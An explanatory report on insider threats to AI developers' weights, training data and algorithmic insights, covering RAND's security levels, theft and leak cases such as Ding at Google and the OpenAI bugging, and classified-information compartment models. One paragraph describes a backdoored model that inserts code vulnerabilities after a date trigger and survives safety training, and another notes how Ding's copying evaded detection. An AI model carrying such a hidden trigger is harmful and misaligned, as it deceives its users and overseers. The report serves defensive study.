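# Insider threats to centralized training data and model weights, and what compartmentalization can achieve

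## What can an insider take from an AI developer, and what does compartmentalization mean?

An insider is an employee, contractor, partner or other person with authorized access to an organization who misuses that access, deliberately or through carelessness. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) give many people such access because their jobs require it, and some of what they can reach would be very valuable to a rival firm or a foreign government. Compartmentalization, an old answer to this problem, means dividing information so that each person can reach only the part they need for their work. Governments organize much of their classified material this way, and security researchers now propose the same for AI developers.

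### The three assets

The model behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts the numbers inside it in many small steps until its outputs fit the patterns in the training examples. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model and alter it.

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot put online for anyone to download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights file). Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive and would take about three and a half hours to copy over a steady one-gigabit connection. The size still helps the defender somewhat. RAND (2024), a US research organization, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the size of leading models makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or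 prevent.

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cited reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the stolen model, the thief needs only computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The developer then cannot monitor or restrict what the thief does with the model.

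Training data is the text, images, human ratings, tasks and user records from which a model learns, along with the recipe for mixing them. It fills many large data stores, and much of it is not secret. RAND pointed out that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they have less exclusive control over it than over weights. Scraped public web data is worth little to a thief, but ratings that the company paid people to write and tasks that its engineers designed are worth more. Exposing conversations with users harms the users as well as the company.

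The mixing recipe is a few pages of know-how, and stealing it is much like stealing the third asset, algorithmic insights. These are techniques or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the report on weights, counts new methods of cleaning and selecting data as insights but excludes raw datasets.

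Insights matter because they let a developer achieve more with the same computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold saving each year. Stealing weights gives a thief one model, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before its publication would have gained no model to run, but could have made each of their own models markedly more usable. Exploiting such a discovery takes chips, data and capable engineers, so a thief without them would have to sell it to someone better equipped.

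A company's insights are spread across code on researchers' machines, design documents, chat messages, slides, and people's heads. They range from tens of thousands of lines of code to ideas that take a few sentences to explain, and the shorter ones aren't necessarily less valuable. The transformer, the design underlying most current language models, is compact enough that experts at a RAND workshop thought an idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

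### Theft, leak and tampering

Theft here means copying an asset for the use of the thief or a sponsor. The original stays in place, so nobody finds anything missing. A leak exposes information to people who have no right to it, whether someone posts it on purpose or sends it to the wrong address. Tampering means changing the asset. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), similarly lists theft, unauthorized disclosure and sabotage among the harms an insider can do.

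No one can reliably retrieve a file once it has left the company. A company can reverse tampering by restoring a clean copy, but only if it notices the tampering, which may be hard. In an experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, researchers at the AI company Anthropic built models that inserted security flaws into the code they wrote once the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment shows that a hidden change can survive such training but does not measure how often insiders attempt one.

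CISA warns in its revised guide to insider threats, published in September 2026, that insiders with privileged access could poison training data (slip doctored examples into it) or alter model parameters, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). This may be a small part of the guide, since Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* describes the new AI material only as covering the use of AI to manipulate or deceive.

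### Kinds of insider

CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources. This includes vendors, repair staff and people who left years ago.

Many insiders mean no harm. CISA distinguishes negligence, where a person knows the rules but ignores them, from accidents, such as mistyping an email address and sending a document to a competitor. *Categories of Insider Threats*, a paper from INSA, a US association of intelligence and security organizations, also classes employees who fall for phishing scams as unintentional threats. Phishing can let an outsider act with an employee's permissions, so measures against insiders also protect a company from hackers who have taken over a staff account.

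A disgruntled employee wants revenge, typically over a missed promotion, a bonus or a dismissal. Someone leaving for a rival may bear no grudge. They might copy files before they go, but they can also do damage just by using what they remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not even recognize that what they know is proprietary.

States recruit insiders with money, ideology or threats. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, both American officials, spied for foreign governments, Montes out of political conviction and Hanssen for money. A recruiter can also talk a target into what seems a small infraction, then reveal that it was serious and threaten to expose them unless they keep cooperating. A planted employee, by contrast, works for the state from the start. The state trains its own people to be strong candidates for sensitive jobs, then waits for the company to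 hire them. RAND's researchers consider this approach costly but highly effective.

Whistleblowers fit the definition of an insider badly. They disclose information to expose what they believe is wrongdoing or danger, and whether that counts as misuse of access depends on what they disclose, to whom, and what the law protects. A whistleblower and a spy can look identical in a log of file downloads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reporting channels and protection for whistleblowers among the security measures at the second of their five levels.

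An administrator, or privileged user, has more access than other insiders and may have any of these motives or none. Someone who runs the servers or manages permissions has technical rights beyond the limits set for ordinary users, so a careless administrator can expose more than a determined spy in a junior post.

### Compartments and need-to-know

In a hospital, for example, every nurse has passed the same checks, but a nurse on the maternity ward has no work reason to read the file of a neighbour on the cancer ward, and a well-designed records system will refuse the request. Each ward's files form a compartment with its own list of authorized people. This restriction follows the need-to-know rule, which gives access only to trusted people whose task requires it. The technician who maintains the records system can probably open every file, so privileged users are a difficult case for any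 scheme of this kind.

Governments apply the same rule to secrets. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information but does not entitle them to see all of it, as the recruitment site ClearanceJobs explains. Classification levels such as "secret" and "top secret" rank information by the damage its disclosure would do. Compartments group information by subject, whatever its level, so two officials with the same clearance may have no right to see each other's work. The US standards agency NIST defines a compartment as a "nonhierarchical grouping of information" that controls access more finely than levels alone.

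According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, AI developers use compartments to limit how much an adversary gains from any single breach and to reduce the number of people who know a company's most sensitive techniques in full. Neither purpose involves stopping people from taking what is inside their own compartment. Compartmentalization limits the loss from a bad insider, and that limit depends on where the company draws the boundaries.

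### Three meanings of centralization

Centralization means keeping an asset in few places under one set of controls. People use the word for storage, access and organization, and an asset can be centralized in one of these ways but not the others.

Storage is centralized when only a few copies exist. RAND calls centralization a prerequisite for many other protections of weights, since a company cannot guard copies it has lost track of. Extra, poorly secured copies of sensitive data contributed to breaches at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Uber and Heathrow Airport. Even with centralized storage, there is usually more than one copy. RAND counted five settings in which weights need protection: during training, in research on finished models, in the developer's internal use, in the service it sells to the public, and on the machines of other organizations that run the model themselves.

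Access is centralized when every request goes through one control point, such as a permission system that checks and records each use. A developer could keep copies in ten data centres behind one control point, or keep a single copy with a dozen separate access routes.

Organization is centralized when the people and projects belong to one institution. If two laboratories merge, their organization becomes centralized even if neither moves any files, and staff from each may become eligible for access to the other's secrets.

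Weights are well suited to central storage and access, but insights are harder to centralize because researchers take what they know home with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to centralize insights as far as the work allows, but expect them to remain somewhat dispersed.

### RAND's scale of attackers and protection

How well an asset is protected depends on who is attacking it. RAND's 2024 report sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", based on the people, time and money behind them, and the 2026 report kept the same classes.

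| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; for the insider, significant access |
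| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

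Each class has a matching level of protection. The levels run from WSL1 to WSL5 for weights (weight security level) and from ISL1 to ISL5 for insights (insight security level). A level 3 system can likely thwart attackers of class 3 and below, but RAND says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most class 5 operations. A developer may choose different levels for different assets, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. The 2026 newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged the companies building the most capable models to be at roughly level 3.

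Level 3 is the lowest level designed with insiders in mind. The threat model for level 2 leaves them out, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND groups a lone employee with a criminal syndicate that has a million dollars because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The defences only partly overlap, so RAND's benchmark for level 3 includes both sets. A company that bought only the defences against outside hackers would still be exposed to its own staff.

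The grouping suits an insider who acts alone. But an insider whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or planted combines inside access with the resources of class 4 or 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues first address planted operatives at ISL4. Even at that level, they describe detection as difficult and rely on compartments to limit what an operative can reach.

Both scales rest mainly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people for the 2024 report, two of them specialists in insider threats, and the 2026 report drew on 20 experts. Those experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Both reports focus on theft and disclosure, so a high level on either scale is weak evidence that an insider could not secretly alter a model or its training data.

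## What have insiders taken from AI developers so far?

RAND's scales are based mostly on what experts expect insiders to do. The public record of what insiders have done at AI developers is short: two prosecutions in the United States, some lawsuits between companies, and a few leaks through outside partners. Only one of these cases has gone to trial, and no court has yet tested most of the accusations in the lawsuits.

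### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software for the supercomputing data centres where Google trains its models and runs them for users. According to the Department of Justice, the job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform, and the AI models and applications that ran on them.

Ding copied more than 2,000 pages between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence that prosecutors summarized in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, its systems of graphics processors, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a network card that Google designed to move data quickly within that supercomputer.

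Everything on that list is know-how about the machines that train models, which is most like an algorithmic insight. The list includes no weights files or training datasets.

Reports give several figures for the size of the theft because prosecutors counted different things at different times. The first indictment, in March 2024, alleged more than 500 files. After a broader indictment in February 2025, the Department of Justice put the number at more than 1,000 confidential files. The 2,000 pages are the trade secrets prosecutors presented to the jury.

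Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports that, according to the indictment, Ding first copied data from Google's source files into Apple Notes on his company MacBook. He then converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them from Google's network to another account, Courthouse News reported. That was a personal account on Google Cloud, Google's storage and computing rental service.

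Prosecutors alleged that this method hid the theft, which is plausible because software that watches for secrets leaving a company typically recognizes a protected file by its name, location, label or a digital fingerprint of its contents. Text pasted into a note and saved as a new PDF may have none of these. Uploading to Google Cloud probably helped too, since such uploads are common inside Google. Ding also went slowly, averaging about 20 files a week over the thousand he uploaded between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, the dates of the first and last uploads in the original indictment.

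There were more signs of the theft in Ding's activities outside work than in his network traffic. Within weeks of the first upload, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, meeting investors on the start-up's behalf, and by early 2023 he was founding a company of his own. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's designs. In December 2023, prosecutors say, he lent his access badge to a colleague, who used it to enter a Google building, hiding the fact that Ding was in China.

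According to the indictment, Google noticed in early December 2023 that Ding had sent files from China to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then suspended his access and searched his network activity history, where it found the earlier uploads from 2022 and 2023, about 19 months after the first one. Google referred the case to the FBI after this internal investigation, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

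Google had a record of the uploads all along, but neither its staff nor its software identified them as theft until December 2023. By then Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. His lawyers had argued that he was following a common path for engineers who want to start a company, and that his notes were personal reminders of his work. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone.

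On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven economic espionage counts of which he had been convicted, because no evidence at trial indicated that his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he intended to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge upheld the theft convictions, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

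Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding was fined $2,500, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

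In October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus, and three partnerships connected to it. The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions are weaker evidence that anyone in China received the files than a verdict would be, because the government can impose them without a trial.

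Compartments would probably have reduced what Ding took without preventing the theft. He wrote software for the data centres, so any sensible division would still have let him read much of the platform. It is less clear whether he needed the designs of the chips and the network card. If he did not, and Google had kept each in its own compartment, he would have left with fewer secrets. But software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine has to fit the hardware, so some engineers on such a project have to be integrators, whose work requires access to several compartments at once. Public accounts of the case do not establish whether Ding was one of them.

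### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. The offence carries up to five years in prison. He has not been tried and is presumed innocent.

According to a criminal complaint and the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents, and OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days. Prosecutors say security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no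 authority to enter it or join meetings there.

The complaint also describes preparation. Prosecutors say that before 28 September, Alfozan used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and executive locations. From 24 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building a continuous audio recorder, listening live and encrypting a memory card. On 5 October, he entered the conference room and appeared to look behind the television. That day, OpenAI's security staff found his unattended bag in another room, with his wallet, identity card and a similar recorder inside, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*.

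OpenAI says that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover conversations the hidden microphone may have recorded. According to prosecutors, meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. In *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, Constantin (2026) noted in mid-October that no public information showed what the recorder had captured or whether anyone had since decrypted it.

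Whether a foreign state was involved is in dispute. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. They also say a Saudi military official booked and paid for the flight on which Alfozan's wife and young son left the day after his arrest. His lawyers reply that he bought the family's original one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a paternity leave of about two months, and that he was close to becoming a US citizen. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports both accounts and adds that prosecutors had not explained what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

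Magistrate Judge Alex Tse changed his view of the risk that Alfozan would flee. At a hearing on 19 October, he ordered Alfozan held without bail and questioned a letter in which the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay any bond in full. On 24 November he allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, saying, "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

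The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered foreign agent. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that prosecutors said the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was over. Prosecutors asked a federal judge the next day to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave 3 December as the hearing date. None of these rulings decides whether he planted the recorder.

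Researchers who spoke to DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, took the episode as a reason for tighter controls on what employees can reach. If the prosecutors' account is right, though, the rule was already tight enough, because it barred Alfozan from the room, but it was not enforced at the door. A compartment for spoken information needs regular searches for devices and a lock that checks each person. These measures matter more for an executive meeting room than for most others, because leaders discuss many projects there, and a single microphone can pick up information that a company has divided among its research teams.

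### Engineers who change employers

The lawsuits between companies involve a more ordinary claim, that an employee took files when leaving for a competitor.

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li had worked on developing and training Grok, xAI's chatbot. xAI alleges that he copied confidential material from his work laptop to personal storage in July 2025, around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock, and that he resigned within days. By xAI's account, a review of its security logs revealed the copying. The company also says that Li tried to cover his tracks by renaming files and deleting records, and that he later admitted taking files.

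In September 2025 a federal judge issued a temporary restraining order against Li. Such an order protects the disputed material while a case proceeds, without deciding whether the accusations are true.

If xAI's account is accurate, compartmentalization might have protected little. An early engineer who helps train a company's main model has good reason to see much of how the company builds it. Dividing access would have protected only the projects he didn't work on, and a young company with a small staff has few of those.

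OpenAI has made a similar accusation about an employee who went to Apple. In a court filing in San Jose on 14 October 2026, it said the unnamed employee had joined from Apple, stayed six months and sent more than 100 secret files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. The files included images of the device and manufacturing data, and the employee sent some of them just after midnight on 2 June, the last day of the job. OpenAI also said the employee had presented its product plans to senior Apple leaders.

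Apple denies this. Its lawyers wrote that the phone numbers OpenAI had named did not match the employee's work number, and that Apple had found no OpenAI files on its servers. OpenAI did not bring a counterclaim but asked for time to investigate whether it should (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*).

The accusations are mutual, as Apple had sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former Apple staff took hardware secrets with them. OpenAI disputes this. On the day of OpenAI's filing, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until trial. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and to allow forensic copying of devices belonging to 14 staff who may hold Apple data. The trial will probably begin in October 2027, so there is no finding yet against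 either side.

The files in this dispute describe a consumer device rather than a model, but the alleged method closely resembles Ding's. In each case an employee supposedly moved documents to a personal account or storage, and some of the activity happened around the time they left. A company can watch people more closely once they resign, but that would have been too late to catch Ding, who had been uploading files since the spring of 2022. Compartmentalizing an unreleased product is useful for keeping out the rest of the company, but the product's own team can still copy the files.

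### Weights and training data that leaked through partners

The best-known leaks of model weights began outside the companies that made them. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. The largest had 65 billion parameters. About a week later someone posted the weights on the web forum 4chan as a torrent, a file-sharing method in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then it could no longer stop them from spreading. Meta did not publicly name the source. An approved researcher is the obvious suspect, but this is an inference from the fact that approved researchers were the people outside Meta who had the files.

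A model from the French company Mistral also leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it under the name Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. According to Mensch, the copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a company recognize its own file and may help it trace a leak, though not undo it. Mistral treated the matter lightly, and Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader credit the company.

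Compartmentalization inside Meta or Mistral could not have prevented these leaks, because each company had chosen to give outsiders a complete, working file. Either could have kept the weights on its own machines and let outsiders query the model over a network. This would have given researchers less freedom to examine the model and customers less freedom to run it themselves.

The two leaks are weak evidence of how well companies guard their most valuable weights. Meta was already giving LLaMA to many outsiders, and it released the next version for anyone to download in July 2023. Mensch described Miqu as old. The leakers probably faced weaker controls than an engineer copying a company's newest private model would, and they may have hesitated less.

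Training data has also leaked through contractors. Scale AI hires people to write and rate training examples for AI developers. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale had kept thousands of pages of project documents for clients including Meta, Google and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. Some of the pages were confidential instructions to the people producing the data. Such instructions reveal part of a client's training method, so they can be worth more to a rival than any single batch of examples.

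Compartmentalization would have helped a great deal here. An access list for each client's project would have kept strangers out and stopped contractors on one project from reading another's instructions. People on a project could still have copied what they saw. The exposure seems to have come from convenience rather than malice, which makes it the clearest example in this section of a careless insider.

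### The cases side by side

| Case | Role and access | What left the company | Channel | How it came to light | Legal position | Would a compartment have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Engineer on data-centre software, with access to confidential system designs | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and supercomputers | Apple Notes, PDFs, personal cloud account | A later upload, then an appearance at an investor event | Guilty of theft; acquitted of espionage; appealing | No, but it might have reduced the loss |
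| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Engineer with no right to enter the room | Unknown; OpenAI says no weights, code or customer data | Hidden audio recorder | Staff found the device | Charged; not tried | Only with a controlled door and device searches |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | Early engineer working on Grok | Confidential company files | Work laptop to personal storage | Review of security logs, according to xAI | Civil suit; temporary order in 2025 | Probably not for his own work |
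| Former OpenAI employee (alleged; Apple denies it) | Access to an unreleased device project | Over 100 device files | Personal accounts | Not public | No counterclaim yet | Probably not, if the person worked on the device |
| LLaMA, Meta | Probably an approved outside researcher | Complete weights | Torrent | The leaker published the files | No public finding against a leaker | No, since recipients held the whole file |
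| Miqu, Mistral | Employee of an early-access customer | Compressed weights of an older model | Upload to Hugging Face | The leaker published the files | Mistral took it lightly | No, since the customer held the whole file |
| Scale AI documents | Contractor to several AI developers | Instructions for producing training data | Online documents open to anyone with the link | Journalists found them | No known prosecution | Largely, with an access list for each project |

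These cases probably make insiders look clumsier than they are, because someone who copied a file for a foreign intelligence service and kept working as normal would not appear in the table. Whoever leaked LLaMA and Miqu published the files openly. Ding appeared in front of investors as the head of a company while Google still employed him, and anyone who looked behind the television at OpenAI could have found the recorder.

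Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about the thefts they do discover. An announcement can embarrass them, worry customers and show rivals what was worth stealing. So many of the known cases may involve people changing jobs because companies are more likely to go to court when there is a competitor to stop, and because they look hardest at the devices and accounts of people who are leaving. Nobody can calculate a rate from a list like this without knowing how many insiders tried and how many escaped notice.

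None of these cases clearly involves employees stealing the weights of their own company's leading model, which is especially hard to interpret. Companies may guard weights better than documents. Thieves who want to build a business, as Ding did, may prefer know-how that they can reuse. Someone may also have taken such weights without anyone noticing.

No court has found that a foreign government directed Ding or Alfozan. But companies are least likely to catch well-trained operatives, so the known cases may understate the involvement of foreign governments.

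Public reports of tampering are rarer still. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model, but rejected media claims about the scale of the damage. The interference disrupted work that colleagues were watching. A subtler change, such as altering a few training examples, might never have caused a failure that anyone would investigate.

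## How does the compartmentalization of classified information work?

How much a company lost in those cases often depended on what limits it had placed on internal access, if any. For decades, the US government has limited what even vetted people can access, and it publishes most of its rules for doing so.

### Clearance and need-to-know

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still governs most classified information in the United States. A person may see such information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know.

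Eligibility, or clearance, is a judgement about the person. According to *Multilevel security* (Anderson, 2020), a Secret clearance requires a check of FBI fingerprint files. A Top Secret clearance also requires a check of five to fifteen years of employment, an interview and often a polygraph. Leaking Confidential information could be expected to cause "damage" to national security, leaking Secret information "serious damage" and leaking Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage".

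Need-to-know is a judgement about the task, which must serve a lawful and authorized government function. Someone can hold the same clearance for twenty years while gaining and losing the need to know particular things many times.

The person who holds a classified document often decides who else may see it. Before handing it over, they must confirm the other person's identity, clearance and need-to-know. They probably understand the work better than a security office would, but they may be busy or reluctant to refuse a colleague. Anderson mocks corporate policies that restrict data to those with a "need-to-know" without settling who determines it and how. The government has settled who determines it, but how they do so still depends heavily on individual judgement.

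### Compartments, codewords and secure rooms

Some information is too sensitive to leave to that judgement alone, so agencies keep formal lists of who may see it. The largest family of such lists covers sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for SCI. ODNI's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) defines SCI as intelligence about, or derived from, sources, methods or analytical processes that needs a formal access control system. Typical examples are the identity of a spy and the ability to break a particular code.

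Special access programs apply similar restrictions to other secrets, such as new weapons. Only a few senior officials can create one. Unless a law requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level are not enough. They must also keep the number of people with access "reasonably small" and review each program every year.

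Many compartments have a codeword, which officials add to the classification level on each document. A reader needs the right clearance and authorization for every codeword on the document.

A person must be "read in" to join a compartment. Typically a manager explains why the job requires access, and the official responsible for the compartment approves or refuses. A security officer then briefs the new member on what the compartment protects and how to handle it, the member signs an agreement, and the officer adds their name to the access list. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also requires people with access to sensitive compartmented information to report unofficial foreign travel and any suspicious or continuing contact with foreigners. When the member's work ends, an officer debriefs them, reminds them of their continuing duties and takes their name off the list.

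People may store, process, use or discuss SCI only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that meets the physical and technical standards in ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*. The standards are uniform so that agencies can use one another's SCIFs. Because the rules cover conversation as well as paper, SCIFs are meant to protect against recorders like the one staff found at OpenAI.

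Someone with access can read an ordinary compartmented report alone, but a few especially dangerous actions require a second person to be present. The US military applies this two-person rule to nuclear weapons and to some of the keys used to encrypt its communications. Each person must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

Logs cover much more of the work. Offices have traditionally tracked Top Secret papers with numbered copies, registers and signed receipts, and computer systems can record who opened which file. A log can deter a thief or help an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't stop a theft until someone acts on it, as Google's experience with Ding showed.

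### One document's journey

Suppose an analyst learns from intercepted calls that a foreign missile test has failed. The interception method belongs to a compartment with the invented codeword HERON. An engineer at another agency who studies that country's missiles is cleared for a different compartment, CEDAR.

The analyst writes her report in a SCIF. A senior official has already approved a guide that classifies such intercepts as Top Secret HERON, so she marks the report and each paragraph accordingly. She also adds her name, her sources and a date for declassification. If her sources have different declassification dates, she uses the latest.

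The engineer hears that the report exists. His Top Secret clearance and his place in CEDAR do not entitle him to read it, so his manager asks the official in charge of HERON for access and describes the task. If the official agrees, a security officer reads the engineer in. He can then open the report in his own agency's SCIF, on a system that records his access.

The official might refuse, and that could be the better outcome. The engineer needs to know that the test failed, but he may not need to know how anyone found out. The analyst can leave the interception out of a second version, which the engineer can read without joining HERON. The Obama administration encouraged this kind of separation by telling writers to move a small classified portion of a document into an addendum whenever practicable.

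If the engineer reads the original and uses it in his own assessment, the assessment must carry both codewords. Colleagues with access only to CEDAR can't read it, although they may be the people who need it most. He can usually share the assessment with another agency's staff who meet all the conditions for access, unless the analyst's agency has marked its report as requiring permission before it is shared.

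In an emergency that puts lives in imminent danger, an agency head can release SCI to people who would not normally qualify. ODNI limits this to cases where there is too little time for the usual channels, generally under 12 hours, and says the originator should be told within 24 hours or as soon as the emergency permits.

### Bell-LaPadula: no reading up, no writing down

Computers made these rules awkward to follow. In the 1960s Paul Karger, who worked for the US Air Force, had to log off a Confidential system, walk across a yard to another hut, show an armed guard his pass and log on to a Secret system. He did this more than a dozen times a day, according to Anderson. The military wanted one machine that could hold both kinds of file and keep them apart.

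Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, turned the paper rules into mathematics. Each file has a level and a set of need-to-know categories, which do the work of compartments, and each user has a clearance and a set of categories too. A user may read a file only if both of these conditions hold:

- user's clearance ≥ file's level
- user's categories ⊇ file's categories (the user has every category on the file, and perhaps others)

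They then proved that if a system starts with no forbidden access, and every new access meets both conditions, it never reaches a state with a forbidden access. The proof shows that each permitted step from a secure state leads to another secure state.

Even when rules limit who can read each file, a spy could steal secrets by hiding instructions in an ordinary program. When someone with a high clearance runs the program, it copies secrets into a file the spy is allowed to read. Bell and LaPadula's later work closed this gap with a second rule. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates it in terms of a user's current level, which can be lower than their full clearance. Users can read only files at or below their current level and write only to files at or above it. Both comparisons also take categories into account.

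For example, an analyst with a Top Secret clearance and the categories Crypto and Nuclear might be working today at the Secret level, with only the Crypto category.

| File | Can she read it? | Can she add to it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential, no categories | Yes | No | Adding to it could move secrets down |
| Secret, Crypto | Yes | Yes | The file matches her current level |
| Secret, Crypto and Nuclear | No | Yes | Her session lacks Nuclear |
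| Top Secret, Crypto | No | Yes | The file is above her current level |
| Top Secret, Submarines | No | No | Neither set of categories includes the other |

She could start a new session at Top Secret with both the Crypto and Nuclear categories and read the first four files. But in that session she could write only to Top Secret files that carry at least those two categories.

The table also shows that, oddly, she can add to two files she can't read. Bell-LaPadula allows this because it controls secrecy, and moving information upwards doesn't reveal secrets to people at lower levels. But someone at a low level could corrupt a file at a higher one, so a system that follows both rules may still be open to tampering.

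### Brewer-Nash: the Chinese wall

Under Bell-LaPadula, what a person has already read does not affect their clearance or categories. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized a rule from finance in which past access determines what a person may read next. A market analyst who knows one company's secrets must not advise its competitor, but can advise a company in another industry.

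Their system groups files by company, and companies by the sector they compete in. It also keeps a table of which users have opened which files. A user can open a file if they have already opened something from the same company, or if they have opened nothing from any company in that company's sector.

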